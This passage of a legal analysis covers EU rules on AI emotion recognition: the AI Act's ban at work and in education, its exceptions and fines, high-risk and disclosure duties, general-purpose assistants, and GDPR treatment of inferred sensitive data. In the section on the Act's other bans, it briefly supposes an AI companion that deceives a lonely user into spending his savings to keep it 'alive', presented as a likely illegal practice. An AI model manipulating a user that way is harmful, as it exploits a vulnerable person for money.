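The guidelines are stricter about software that tracks the emotional tone of a team's video calls. They treat it as prohibited even though it is typically meant to prevent conflict and help colleagues understand each other, so a good intention is not enough. An employer who relies on the training example would be safer making the results technically inaccessible to managers than promising that managers won't look at them.

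### Schools, courses and apps

The ban covers public and private education institutions that teach people of any age, in person or online, including vocational schools and continuing training. It also protects applicants during admissions. According to the guidelines, these institutions are normally officially accredited and can issue a certificate, or offer courses that students must attend to obtain one. A website that sells courses and issues its own unaccredited certificates is a borderline case, because "normally" allows exceptions.

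Whether the ban covers a language app that infers emotions depends on the setting. An adult may use the app at home to practise Spanish, but the ban applies if a school requires its students to use the same app.

In the guidelines' example, exam software that tracks students' eyes to catch cheating becomes illegal if the school also uses it to detect anxiety or emotional arousal. The Future of Privacy Forum considers it unclear whether the ban covers exam monitoring that identifies emotions only as a secondary function. The example largely resolves this for schools that use the function. If a school has switched it off, the software does not infer emotions, though the school may have to prove that.

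A camera that infers the emotions of everyone in a classroom operates in both settings the ban covers, since the students are in education and the teacher is at work.

### Medical reasons

When the EU's data protection authorities called for a ban in 2021, they suggested exceptions for health and research, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. The final text instead makes exceptions for medical and safety reasons. Separately, Article 2(6) says the Act doesn't apply to systems developed and used solely for scientific research, so a university laboratory may be able to study students' emotions with software that its lecturers couldn't use in class.

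The European Commission interprets the medical exception narrowly, limiting therapeutic uses to medical devices with a CE mark, the manufacturer's declaration that a product meets EU requirements. The exception doesn't cover monitoring general wellbeing, motivation or job satisfaction, or using software to detect burnout or depression among staff. Wolters Kluwer observes that office wellness programmes are often closely linked to tracking productivity.

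The guidelines allow emotion recognition that assists people with autism or improves accessibility for blind or deaf people. An autistic employee might use such software to learn how her colleagues seem to feel. The software would then infer her colleagues' emotions for her benefit, and they may well object. It is also unclear whether such an aid needs a CE mark, since helping someone understand her colleagues is not obviously therapy.

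Denmark's digital agency gives accessibility as an example too. Its one-page guide, Digitaliseringsstyrelsen's *Forbudt brug af AI* ("Prohibited use of AI"), allows a system only if it is used exclusively for medical or safety reasons and contributes substantially to people's life and health. The word "exclusively" isn't in the article, but Recital 44 refers to systems used "strictly" for these reasons.

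### Safety reasons and a stress alarm

The ban's safety exception covers only the protection of life and health, not property. A shop therefore may not scan its cashiers' faces for nervousness to prevent theft.

A harder example is a wristband that measures the pulse and skin conductance of a worker at an industrial saw and warns her when it detects stress. Her pulse is a source of biometric data and the European Commission treats stress like an emotion, so the employer needs the exception. As with measuring boredom, the guidelines permit this only if there is a specific danger, and the saw probably qualifies, but an accountant's office work would not.

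Even when the work is dangerous, the European Commission requires the monitoring to be strictly necessary and proportionate, with limits on its duration, its scale and the people it covers. It suggests that employers obtain a reasoned written opinion from an expert beforehand. Employers must also consider whether something less intrusive would work. For example, a guard that stops the blade when a hand comes near might protect the worker better, without inferring her emotions. The Commission also notes in its guidelines that continuous monitoring by wearable devices may increase stress, so a stress alarm could add to the worker's stress.

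If the wristband passes these tests, the worker should wear it only while she operates the saw, and the employer may not use the readings for another purpose, such as judging her performance. It is less clear what he may do after a week of repeated alarms. The safety argument weakens as the consequences for her become more lasting. Taking her off the saw for the afternoon serves safety, but moving her permanently to a worse-paid job looks more like a judgement of her as a worker.

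A device that detects only fatigue falls outside the ban, because fatigue is not an emotion under Recital 18. *Prohibited AI practices*, a guide by the Dutch law firm Law & More, mistakenly gives driver fatigue as an example of the safety exception. An employer using such a device doesn't have to meet the exception's strict conditions. Wolters Kluwer describes a headband that uses brain waves to detect fatigue and brief lapses into sleep, and alerts the wearer. If its maker added a reading for stress, the employer would need the exception for that reading.

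### Fines and the first inspections

Breaches of the Act's bans carry its highest fines. Article 99 caps them at €35 million or, for a company, 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €1 billion could be fined up to €70 million. For small and medium-sized companies, the cap is the lower of the two figures. The 2026 amendments didn't reduce these caps. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) gives the same maximum for a ban on sexual deepfakes that took effect on 2 December. Each member state decides whether its public bodies can be fined at all, so a private school might face a large fine for a breach that a state school couldn't be fined for.

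In paragraph 57 of the guidelines, the European Commission says that the bans should be interpreted narrowly because the fines are high. It then interprets "emotion", "workplace" and "education institution" broadly and the exceptions narrowly, which widens the ban. An employer facing a fine could cite paragraph 57 to challenge much of the Commission's reading of Article 5(1)(f).

National market surveillance authorities enforce the ban, and the European Data Protection Supervisor does so for the EU's own institutions. They can act on their own initiative or after a complaint. Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach may complain, including a worker or her union. If a case has effects in other countries, the authority must inform the European Commission, which can decide under a special procedure whether the practice is prohibited.

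Member states had to name their supervisory authorities by 2 August 2025, but some were late. In February 2026 the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens criticised delays in appointing and funding supervisors, and rated progress on their legal powers in the Netherlands as insufficient. According to Law & More, the Dutch law that would appoint them is still a bill. The ban applies despite these delays, and the firm points out that the data protection authority can already act under the GDPR and that people harmed by a prohibited system can sue for damages. Employers also need their works council's consent for this kind of monitoring.

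No fine or court ruling under Article 5(1)(f) appears to have become public by early December 2026. The Hungarian decision against Budapest Bank predates the ban and was based on the GDPR. Digitaliseringsstyrelsen's *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet* (2026) announced in September that the Danish agency had completed its first inspections for prohibited AI practices, including in telemarketing. Those inspections may have covered emotion inference, since telemarketers are likely to use voice analysis, but they could equally have been looking for illegal manipulation.

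### How the Dutch authority reads the ban

On 31 October 2024, before the ban took effect, the Dutch data protection authority published its interpretation for public comment. According to DataGuidance's *Netherlands*, the authority considers that the ban covers identifying emotions as well as inferring them, and that it extends to working from home and online learning. The Future of Privacy Forum adds that the authority's interpretation includes recruitment and applications to schools. The authority agrees with the Commission on all these points. It also interprets the ban as applying only when biometric data is used, so the worker's chat score would again fall outside it.

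The authority may differ from the Commission on what counts as biometric data. Like the Future of Privacy Forum, it says that the AI Act's definition must be interpreted in light of the GDPR's. But it may not have meant to include the GDPR's requirement that the data allow or confirm a person's unique identification, and it wrote this three months before the Commission published its guidelines.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American campaign group, responded in comments dated 17 December (EPIC, 2024). According to Wolters Kluwer, it warned that developers could present emotion recognition as merely detecting visible expressions. The authority published a summary of the responses in February 2025 (PONT Data&Privacy, *Responses and next steps call ban emotion recognition*, 2025). *Dutch Regulators Call for Clarity on AI Emotion Recognition Ban* (Werner, 2025) reports that respondents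 found "emotions", "intentions" and "physical states" poorly defined, and didn't know whether software that detects stress or fatigue from employees' faces was legal. The authority said it would contribute to European discussions on how to interpret the ban.

In July 2025 the Dutch data protection authority called emotion recognition "dubious and risky", MLex reports. Security Management's *AP waarschuwt voor inzetten AI bij herkennen van emoties* includes one of the authority's examples, a chatbot that recognises a person's emotions and can therefore reply with more empathy. Such a chatbot may use only typed text, so the authority's concerns extend to a practice that Article 5(1)(f), as the authority reads it, would not ban.

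### Stricter rules for workers

Article 2(11) of the AI Act lets member states keep or introduce rules on employers' use of AI that protect workers better than the Act does, so they don't have to wait for the Court of Justice to settle the ban's limits. Collective agreements can also give workers more protection. The European Commission gives the example of a national law that forbids emotion recognition at work even for medical purposes. A country could presumably also forbid employers to score typed messages for emotion. The EU has already adopted stricter rules, in the Platform Work Directive, for people who work through apps. Article 2(11) mentions only workers, however, so a government that wanted to give students the same protection would need another legal basis.

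## High-risk status, disclosure duties and general-purpose models

The ban in Article 5(1)(f) leaves many uses of emotion recognition legal. For example, a call centre may score its customers' voices for anger, and a game studio may score its players' faces for excitement. These systems are high-risk under point 1(c) of Annex III, so companies must meet a long list of requirements to sell or use them. The same applies to systems that employers use under the medical or safety exception, such as a wristband that monitors a saw operator's stress.

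### What high-risk status requires

Most of the duties fall on the provider. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) lists risk management, data governance, technical documentation, record-keeping, information for deployers and human oversight. For instance, the maker of call-centre software would have to consider how a wrong "angry" label could harm a caller, and whether its training recordings represent the accents and ages of future callers. The maker would also have to design the software so that staff can overrule it.

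Article 15 also requires a high-risk system to be accurate enough for its purpose and the provider to state its accuracy in the instructions. It is unclear what "accurate" means for emotion recognition. A vendor could truthfully report that its software agrees with listeners' labels 80% of the time without knowing how many of the callers were really angry. The European Commission plans separate guidelines on the requirements, which may clarify this.

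Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must check that it meets the requirements. Makers of hiring software can do this themselves. Makers of emotion recognition systems need an independent body to assess the system unless they have followed official technical standards or equivalent specifications. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, was ready by then. If the rest aren't ready in time, a company selling a system that infers emotions from voices will need an outside assessor, but a company selling one that scores job applicants' written answers can still assess it itself.

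Deployers have lighter duties. They must follow the instructions, put competent people in charge of oversight and keep the system's logs for at least six months. Public bodies, such as police forces, and private companies that provide public services must also assess the effect on people's fundamental rights before they start using the system. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission is taking comments on a template for this assessment until 15 January 2027. A company that breaches the high-risk duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, less than half the maximum for a banned practice.

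None of these duties applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act less than a month before the duties were due to start. It moved the starting date for systems listed in Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as the law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

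The Act exempts high-risk systems that were on the market before a cut-off date, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. A watchmaker that launched a mood monitor before that date could keep selling it unchanged indefinitely. But even older systems must comply by 2 August 2030 if they are intended for public authorities.

### Body cameras, concerts and watches

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published on 19 May 2026, cover emotion recognition in paragraphs 171 to 177. The stakes in their examples vary greatly. A police body camera could influence whether an officer uses force, while a smart watch's mood monitor suggests ways for its wearer to feel better. Concert cameras help decide where to send extra security staff, and call-centre software may pass an angry customer to a human agent or only collect satisfaction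 statistics.

All of these systems are high-risk, and the maker of the watch has the same core duties as the maker of the body camera. The European Commission considers even the watch intrusive. That view is defensible, because repeatedly being labelled sad may affect how a wearer sees herself. But that harm is much less serious than a mistaken arrest, and the Act has no middle category for emotion recognition.

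Under Article 6(3), the provider of an Annex III system can avoid high-risk status if the system does only a limited task, such as preparing for an assessment that a person will make, and poses no significant risk. This exemption never applies if the system profiles people, which means automatically using personal data to evaluate aspects of their lives, such as health, behaviour or performance at work. Software that infers how an identifiable person feels will almost always profile that person. This probably explains why the Commission's July guidelines on transparency treat all emotion recognition that isn't banned as high-risk. Adding a human reviewer doesn't change the classification, since the Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems anyway.

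The draft isn't binding, but Simon, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *AI Act Update*, expect it to influence how regulators classify systems. The Commission closed its consultation in July (Borak, 2026, *Draft EU guidelines could classify more AI systems as high-risk, industry warns*) and does not appear to have published a final version by early December 2026. The July transparency guidelines nevertheless refer readers to the classification guidelines for the meaning of "emotion recognition system", so companies must consult a draft to interpret a duty that already applies to them.

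### Telling people about the system

That duty is in Article 50(3), which requires deployers to inform people exposed to an emotion recognition system that it is operating. The Omnibus did not postpone it. The law firm Steptoe notes that the Act's transparency duties generally kept their date of 2 August 2026. The one exception concerns Article 50(2), on marking AI-generated content, and gave some providers with systems already on the market until 2 December 2026. A call centre that uses software to infer callers' emotions must therefore tell them so for sixteen months before the Act requires anyone to show that the software works.

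The notice can be short. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), Article 50(3) doesn't require the deployer to explain why it uses the system, though data protection law may. The deployer can give the notice in writing, aloud or with an icon, as long as it is clear and accessible. The Commission's example is a pop-up that appears before a computer game starts and tells the player that the game records her face to capture her emotions. By that standard, a recorded message that "calls may be monitored for quality" would not be enough, because it doesn't mention emotions.

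People must receive the information no later than their first exposure to the system, even if the analysis happens later. If a company decides in December to run emotion recognition on recordings of calls from the spring, it can no longer inform the callers during those calls. The guidelines don't discuss such a case, but the safest course would be to contact the callers before the analysis or leave their recordings out.

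The disclosure duty covers everyone exposed to the system, including children. If call-centre software processes both voices on a call, both the worker and the customer should be told. Police may use emotion recognition without telling people if the law permits this for detecting, preventing or investigating crimes, subject to safeguards. The European Commission notes that this exception is easier to meet than the others in Article 50, which require a law that explicitly authorises the secret use. Giving notice doesn't make an unlawful system lawful, so an employer who tells workers about a banned system is still violating the workplace ban.

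Article 50(3) puts the duty to inform on the deployer, but a woman who wears the smart watch for her own purposes is not a deployer, because her use is personal. If the watch does all the processing itself, perhaps nobody has to inform her. If it sends her data to the maker's servers, the maker could be both provider and deployer of the service, as the studio in the computer-game example presumably is.

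### What a general-purpose system is for

The intended purpose of a general-purpose assistant that accepts speech is hard to determine. Its supplier may promote it only for translation, tutoring and customer service, although it can also detect from a caller's voice that she is upset.

The Act applies high-risk status to AI systems and has separate rules for general-purpose models. A model becomes a system when someone adds other parts, such as a chat interface. A company that sells access to a model may therefore have no high-risk duties for it. If the company also offers a chatbot built on the model, it is the provider of a system and has to consider whether the chatbot's purpose makes it high-risk.

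In paragraph 12 of its draft, the European Commission treats high-risk uses as part of a system's intended purpose if the supplier presents the system as suitable for all kinds of tasks and doesn't consistently exclude those uses. The Commission considers this especially likely where the uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. Excluding a use in the terms of service won't help a supplier whose advertising promotes it.

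Taken literally, paragraph 12 would make many general-purpose assistants high-risk. An assistant sold "for any business task" can sort job applications and, if it accepts audio, infer emotions from voices. Borak reports that business groups object to the draft partly because it could put general-purpose AI in the high-risk category.

The Act's wording gives them a good argument, because it bases the intended purpose on what the provider specifies and has a separate term, "reasonably foreseeable misuse", for uses outside that purpose. If a foreseeable use becomes an intended one whenever the provider fails to exclude it, the difference between the two largely disappears. The Commission could reply that a provider who sells a product as suitable for everything should expect regulators to hold it to that claim. That reply works for hiring, which is an obvious business task, but it is weaker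 for an ability that the provider never mentions and may not have designed.

Paragraph 173 of the same draft, on AI companions (chatbots that people use for friendship or romance), is milder. The European Commission writes that language-based companions "are not specifically classified as high-risk". Some could still be high-risk if their makers intend them to infer emotions from biometric data, for example during voice or video calls. (The paragraph cites point 1(b), on biometric categorisation, apparently by mistake.) A companion that reads only typed messages can therefore respond to its user's sadness without falling under point 1(c).

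Under paragraph 173, a companion qualifies only if its maker intends it to infer emotions, for instance because the maker advertises that it can hear when you've had a bad day. Footnote 152 of the Commission's 2025 guidelines uses a capability test, and if that test applied here, almost any companion with voice calls could qualify. The two don't strictly contradict each other, because the footnote concerns the ban and the paragraph concerns high-risk status. But Article 3(39) defines emotion recognition by the system's purpose, so paragraph 173 is the better guide to both.

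The Commission's draft also partly answers the Future of Privacy Forum's question about secondary functions, such as mood detection in a meeting tool. It says that evaluating people can be one of a system's several purposes, and the same reasoning should apply to inferring emotions. A mood feature mentioned in the tool's manual would then make the tool an emotion recognition system, even if few customers use it. The draft also says that a system can be high-risk before anyone has used it, because the provider must classify it before sale. It leaves open how to classify a tool that can infer moods if its maker has neither documented nor advertised this.

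A vendor also can't avoid high-risk status by dividing the work between programs. Under paragraph 75, regulators should assess connected components as one system if together they serve a high-risk purpose, including when AI agents pass tasks to one another. For example, one program might note that a customer "raised her voice", and a language model might conclude from the note that she is angry. A vendor that sells the two together for judging customers' moods is selling an emotion recognition system.

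### When a customer becomes the provider

Under Article 25(1)(c), a company takes on the provider's duties if it changes the intended purpose of an existing system, expressly including a general-purpose one, so that the system becomes high-risk. Suppose a chain of shops connects a voice assistant to its telephone line and instructs it to rate every caller's mood, although the supplier clearly rules out emotion recognition. The chain would have to document the system, manage its risks and arrange its assessment, even though it didn't build the model and can't inspect its training data.

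The original supplier must normally give the new provider information and technical access. But it doesn't have to hand over its documentation if it has clearly specified that customers may not turn its system into a high-risk one. Such an exclusion also keeps the supplier's own system out of the high-risk category. If the shops ignore the exclusion, they could be left with duties they can't realistically fulfil, which may be a good reason for them not to build the mood rating.

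This division of responsibility could change if the supplier had marketed its assistant for every purpose without excluding emotion recognition. Under paragraph 12 of the draft, the Commission would then treat the assistant as high-risk from the start. Article 25(1)(c) applies only to a system that wasn't already high-risk, so the supplier would remain responsible as its provider, and the shops would ordinarily be deployers with lighter duties.

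It is also unclear how much a customer has to do to change a system's purpose. Building a permanent mood rating into a telephone line seems enough. A manager who uploads one recording and asks whether the customer on it sounded angry has arguably only used the assistant once outside its intended purpose, without changing that purpose. The European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which may clarify this.

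### The other route to high-risk status for typed text

A system that infers emotions only from the content of typed messages can't be high-risk under point 1(c) of Annex III, because it uses no biometric data. It can still be high-risk under points 3 and 4, which cover education and employment and don't specify a kind of data.

Point 4 includes systems intended for recruiting people, deciding on promotion or dismissal, and monitoring or evaluating workers' performance and behaviour. Software that scores a support worker's chat messages is therefore high-risk if its provider intends employers to use the scores to evaluate her. The Article 6(3) exemption does not apply, because scoring a named worker for that purpose is profiling. The Commission reads the workplace ban as not covering her chat score, but from December 2027 the software will have to meet the same general requirements as emotion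 recognition in a call centre.

Some employers' tools may still fall outside point 4. The vendor of a dashboard that tracks "morale" could argue that it measures feelings, which are neither performance nor behaviour. The argument is weak if the dashboard shows a score beside each worker's name, because the score is based on what she writes and a manager could easily use it to evaluate her. It is stronger if the software never scores individuals and reports only on a whole department.

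Under the Commission's draft, point 4 applies broadly in recruitment. Cuatrecasas explains that the draft treats analysing and filtering applications as one high-risk process if the analysis may restrict access to jobs. A program that reads cover letters and labels applicants "enthusiastic" or "hesitant" would therefore be high-risk even if a different program rejected the hesitant ones.

Point 3 is narrower. It covers systems for admissions, evaluating learning outcomes, assessing what level of education suits a student, and detecting prohibited behaviour during tests. An essay-marking program that factors in how confident the student sounds would be high-risk. A program that reads pupils' messages for signs of distress and alerts the school counsellor has none of these purposes, so it seems to fall outside point 3, although a false alarm could matter a good deal to a pupil.

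Article 50(3) doesn't require a notice for inference from text, but employers will have a similar duty under Article 26. Before using a high-risk system at work, they must inform the affected workers and their representatives. If the system helps them make decisions about people, such as whom to promote, they must tell those people too. If a deployer bases a decision on the system's output and the decision significantly affects someone, Article 86 gives that person a right to an explanation. But a shop that infers anger from customers' emails normally has none of these duties.

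Two of the Act's bans apply to any kind of data and in every setting. Both have been in effect since February 2025, according to the European Commission's overview, *AI Act*. Article 5(1)(a) forbids systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions, and Article 5(1)(b) forbids systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. Neither forbids inferring emotions by itself, and both require significant harm or a reasonable likelihood of it. An AI companion that infers from a user's typed messages that he is lonely, then deceives him into spending his savings to keep it "alive", could break the first ban. The second is harder to apply to him because it doesn't list emotional states, such as loneliness, among the vulnerabilities.

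### South Korea and Brazil

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, has a category of "high-impact AI" that resembles the EU's high-risk category but doesn't name emotion recognition. Its entry on biometric information covers only analysis for criminal investigations and arrests, and defines the information as features that can identify a person. A Korean call centre that scores the emotion in its customers' voices is therefore probably not using high-impact AI. The category does include hiring, loan decisions and other judgements that significantly affect a person's rights, as well as the assessment of school pupils. These entries are similar to points 3 and 4 of Annex III, so a Korean recruiter who rates candidates' enthusiasm could face the same duties whether the software analyses their voices or their written answers. The government can add other areas by decree.

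Brazil's Bill 2338 of 2023 is closer to the EU's approach. The version that the Federal Senate approved in December 2024 lists emotion recognition as high-risk, but the entry refers to biometric identification and authentication systems "for the recognition of emotions". A system can infer emotions without identifying or authenticating anyone, so a vendor whose software can't recognise individuals could argue that the entry doesn't cover it. The EU's original proposal of 2021 might have left out such software too. The Senate's text doesn't ban emotion recognition at work or in education. It classifies AI for recruiting and evaluating workers as high-risk whatever data the AI uses, so that entry could cover AI that scores a worker's voice or her messages.

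## Inferred and collected sensitive data in European data protection law

An EU employer who scores workers' emotions using only the text of their chats may avoid the AI Act's rules on emotion recognition, but the GDPR still applies. It covers software that processes personal data from any source, including a worker's voice and messages. Its requirements are stricter if the emotion score counts as special category data under Article 9. Even if it doesn't, the employer needs a lawful basis, such as a legitimate interest, and must follow the GDPR's general principles.

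### Whether a guess is personal data

Article 4(1) defines personal data as "any information relating to" an identified or identifiable person. A score beside the worker's name seems to fit this definition, though the score is an opinion and may be wrong. The Court of Justice has twice decided how the definition applies to opinions, but in both cases the opinions came from people.

In *YS* (C-141/12, 2014), applicants for residence permits in the Netherlands asked for the internal notes in which officials had assessed their applications. The Court held that the facts about the applicants in these notes were personal data but the legal analysis was not. An applicant can check whether a note gives her nationality correctly, but the analysis concerned how the law applied to her. The Court did not think data protection law was meant to let people inspect officials' reasoning.

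After *Nowak* (C-434/16, 2017), an employer would find it very hard to argue that a mood score is an assessment and not information about the worker. Peter Nowak had failed an accountancy exam in Ireland and wanted to see his script. The Court held that both his answers and the examiner's comments were his personal data. It reasoned that information can be subjective, and that it relates to a person if its content, purpose or effect links it to them. Any one of these links is enough, and a mood score has all three because it describes the worker, helps the employer judge her and can change how the employer treats her.

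A wrong score is personal data too. The GDPR gives people a right to have inaccurate personal data corrected, which would make little sense if an error took information outside the definition. The employer may still be able to rely on *YS* to argue that other documents, such as a lawyer's note on whether he may act on the score, are not personal data.

The Court added in *Nowak* that the examiner's comments were also information about the examiner. Similarly, the label "angry at the manager" is probably personal data about the manager as well as the worker.

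In *EDPS v SRB* (C-413/23 P, 2025), the Court held that an opinion is necessarily closely linked to the person who expresses it. A message in which the worker calls the new rota unfair is therefore her personal data before any software scores it. But the Court also held that coded data can be personal for the organisation that holds the key and not for a recipient who has no reasonable means of identifying anyone. If an employer replaced names with numbers before sending messages to a model's supplier, the employer would still have to comply with the GDPR. The supplier might not have to, unless it could tell from the messages who wrote them, as is often possible with chat messages.

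The company assistant's sympathetic reply may contain no separate statement about the worker's mood. The lack of such a statement matters less under the GDPR than under a law on emotion inference, because the stored conversation is personal data anyway. The worker who asks a chatbot at home about her sister's message is exempt from the GDPR because her use is purely personal, but the company that runs the chatbot is not exempt.

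### Why emotion is not a special category

Article 9 lists racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, trade union membership, genetic data, biometric data used to identify someone uniquely, health, sex life and sexual orientation. The list is closed and doesn't include emotion, so an emotion score falls under Article 9 only if it involves health data, uses biometric data to identify the person, or reveals something else on the list.

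The GDPR defines biometric data more strictly than the AI Act does, and Article 9 covers such data only when someone uses them for identification. Suppose a bank checks a caller's identity by her voiceprint and then scores her mood from the same recording. The identity check involves special category data, but the mood score doesn't become special category data just because it came from the same recording.

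Häuselmann and Fosch-Villaronga conclude that a detected emotion never counts as special category data in itself, whatever technique the software uses. This is convincing for the six basic emotions they discuss, which include anger and sadness, but too broad as a rule for all emotion software output. "Depressed", for example, can describe an illness as well as a mood, and the GDPR's definition of health data includes mental health.

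The classification also affects advertising. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online services, bans online platforms from targeting advertisements through profiling that uses special category data. Häuselmann and Fosch-Villaronga give the example of a platform that shows a user a video game advertisement because it has detected that she is sad. If sadness is not health data, this particular ban doesn't cover that advertisement.

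### Facts that reveal other facts

A company can hold sensitive information without having asked for it. The leading case, *Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (2022), began in Lithuania. National law required the head of a publicly funded environmental organisation to declare his private interests, and an ethics commission published such declarations online, including the name of a spouse or partner. A reader can often guess the declarant's sexual orientation from that name, even though the name is not sensitive in itself. The Court of Justice of the EU decided that publishing the name counted as processing special category data.

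Article 9 of the GDPR covers data "revealing" political opinions but data "concerning" health or sexual orientation, and "concerning" seems to require a more direct link. The Court refused to treat the two groups differently. It pointed out that the GDPR's own definition of health data uses the word "reveal", and that a narrow reading would weaken the protection the law is meant to give. This matters for mood software because health is in the "concerning" group.

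*Meta Platforms* (C-252/21, 2023) concerned Meta's collection of data about what Facebook users did on other websites and apps. A visit to a gay dating site or a political party's page can reveal sexual orientation or political opinions, which are both on the Article 9 list. The Court held that the prohibition applies if the processing allows such information to be revealed, regardless of whether the information is correct or whether the company was trying to obtain it.

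In *Lindenapotheke* (C-21/23, 2024), a German pharmacist sold medicines through Amazon, and a competitor sued him over his handling of customers' data. The Court treated the orders as health data because they linked a named customer to a medicine and its uses. The medicines needed no prescription and a customer might have been buying for someone else, but it was enough that the medicine was probably for the customer.

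False information about a person can also be sensitive data. In *Russmedia* (C-492/23, 2025), an unknown person had posted an advertisement on a Romanian marketplace that falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services. The Court treated the advertisement as containing sensitive data about her. An employer therefore can't avoid Article 9 by arguing that its software is unreliable.

The Court has not settled how likely an inference must be, or how much effort it may take, for data to count as sensitive. Verfassungsblog (2025), a constitutional law blog, notes that Article 9 is hard to apply because AI can make almost any data relevant to it. Horiuchi cites a study in which Balliu and colleagues predicted changes in the severity of people's depression from smartphone data collected in the background. If data are sensitive whenever software could infer an illness from them, almost every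 phone and chat archive contains health data.

The Court's cases don't require going that far, because an ordinary reader could have drawn the inference in each. A workable limit would be to consider what the company's own processing can reveal. Stored chat messages that never mention illness would then not be health data merely because some language model could detect depression in them. They would become health data once the company set up a model to look for it. It is unclear whether the Court would accept this limit, since it held in *Meta Platforms* that the company's aim is irrelevant.

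### Three labels for one worker

Suppose the employer's software reads the worker's messages and labels her "sad today". The label is ordinary personal data, because most sad people are not ill. That could change if the software stores the label every day, because after two months of "sad" a manager might reasonably suspect depression. The record could then indirectly reveal information about her health. If the software used her pulse instead of her messages, Article 9 would apply from the start, because Häuselmann and Fosch-Villaronga count the pulse itself as health data.

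The label "shows signs of depression" is health data even if it is wrong and even if the software inferred it only from typed words. An employer would need an exception under Article 9 of the GDPR to process it, and few are likely to apply. Explicit consent must be freely given, which is doubtful when an employer asks an employee for it. The exception for occupational medicine requires a professional bound by secrecy, so it would not cover a team leader. The GDPR can therefore forbid a text-based inference that the AI Act's workplace ban, as the European Commission reads it, does not cover.

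The label "angry at the manager" is normally ordinary personal data. It could fall under Article 9 if the context revealed something on that article's list, for example if the software recorded that an employee was angry because the manager had refused to meet her union. Under *Meta Platforms*, it would be no defence that the employer had wanted only to measure morale.

### The attempt to narrow Article 9

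In November 2025, a draft of the Digital Omnibus leaked. The Omnibus is a European Commission proposal to amend several digital laws, including the GDPR. (The Omnibus that amended the AI Act in 2026 was a separate proposal.) *Text of the internal draft amendments on the GDPR and ePrivacy* (2025), an analysis by the Austrian privacy organisation noyb, sets out the leaked wording. Under that draft, for matters such as health and political opinions, Article 9 of the GDPR would have covered only data that "directly reveals" them about a specific person.

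A recital explained that this would exclude information that could be inferred only through "comparison, cross-referencing, collation or deduction". As noyb points out, the Commission took the Court's language from the Lithuanian case and reversed its conclusion. According to Digital Watch's *The future of EU data protection under the Omnibus Package*, an explicit statement such as "I am Muslim" would still have been protected, but a pattern of visits to a health clinic would not.

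The draft justified this on grounds of proportionality. According to the recital, indirect data usually carry no significant risk, so the general principles are enough. This is unpersuasive for mental health at work, though it may be true of a shopping list. An employer who infers that a worker is depressed can pass her over for promotion as easily as an employer she has told. noyb also identifies the perverse result that people who published their illness would get stronger protection than people who tried to hide it.

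The draft's effect on the label "shows signs of depression" is less certain. The worker's messages would not have revealed her health directly, but the label arguably would have. However, the recital also excluded information that did not concern a specific person "with certainty", so an employer could have argued that a probability was not enough.

The Commission dropped the change before publishing its proposal on 19 November 2025, as IAPP's *European Commission proposes significant reforms to GDPR, AI Act* reports. Anu Talus, who chairs the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, had called the idea "concerning". *EDPB chair relieved changes to sensitive data scope dropped from GDPR amendments* (Newman, 2025) reports that she was "quite relieved" by its removal.

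The published proposal instead adds an exception for developing and operating AI. According to a note from the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, the exception should apply only when a company does not aim to process sensitive data but some remain anyway. In their joint opinion, the EDPB and EDPS (2026) welcomed an exception for such "incidental and residual" data but asked for changes. The law firm Osborne Clarke says the authorities would not let a company use the exception if sensitive data are at the core of its system.

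The exception would matter for general-purpose assistants because users mention their illnesses without being asked. The supplier of an office assistant could rely on it when a worker mentions her depression while asking for help with a letter, but the seller of a tool designed to find depressed workers could not. The company's intention would therefore help decide whether it may process sensitive data, even though intention is irrelevant to whether data are sensitive.

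Under the leaked version of the exception, a company that found sensitive data in its system had to remove them or, if removal took disproportionate effort, prevent the system from using them to produce outputs. An assistant that replies to the worker's remark about her depression, even sympathetically, is using the remark to produce an output, so its supplier might need another exception, such as her explicit consent.

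The proposal is not yet law. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reports that they want to keep the GDPR's existing definition of personal data. The European Parliament has moved more slowly. Its members have proposed more than 1,000 amendments, according to GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*, and divisions in the largest political group led it to pause its negotiations, according to *Digital Omnibus* by the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv. Parliament does not appear to have adopted a position by early December 2026, so the Court's broad reading of Article 9 remains the law.

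### The rules for an ordinary mood score

If the worker's label is only "frustrated", the employer needs one of the six lawful bases in Article 6. Her consent will rarely count as freely given, so he will probably rely on legitimate interests. He must have a genuine interest, need the processing to pursue it, and show that her interests and rights do not outweigh it. If he wants to know whether a new rota is causing trouble, it will be hard to show that he needs to score every message, because he could ask the staff or run an anonymous survey.

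The member states' version of the Omnibus contains a new Article 88bis on legitimate interests and AI, which could make this easier for him. noyb's *AI*, a response to the vote, argues that the article would automatically give companies an overriding interest in processing personal data "in the context of AI", with no real new safeguards. If that reading is right, an employer might have a stronger legal basis for scoring messages with a language model than for having a manager read them. The EDPB and EDPS consider a special provision unnecessary, because companies can already rely on legitimate interests for AI in some cases.

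The employer must also process the data fairly and openly. He can't collect messages to run a helpdesk and then secretly use them to monitor moods. The worker can ask for a copy of her scores, and can object to the scoring if the employer relies on legitimate interests as its legal basis.

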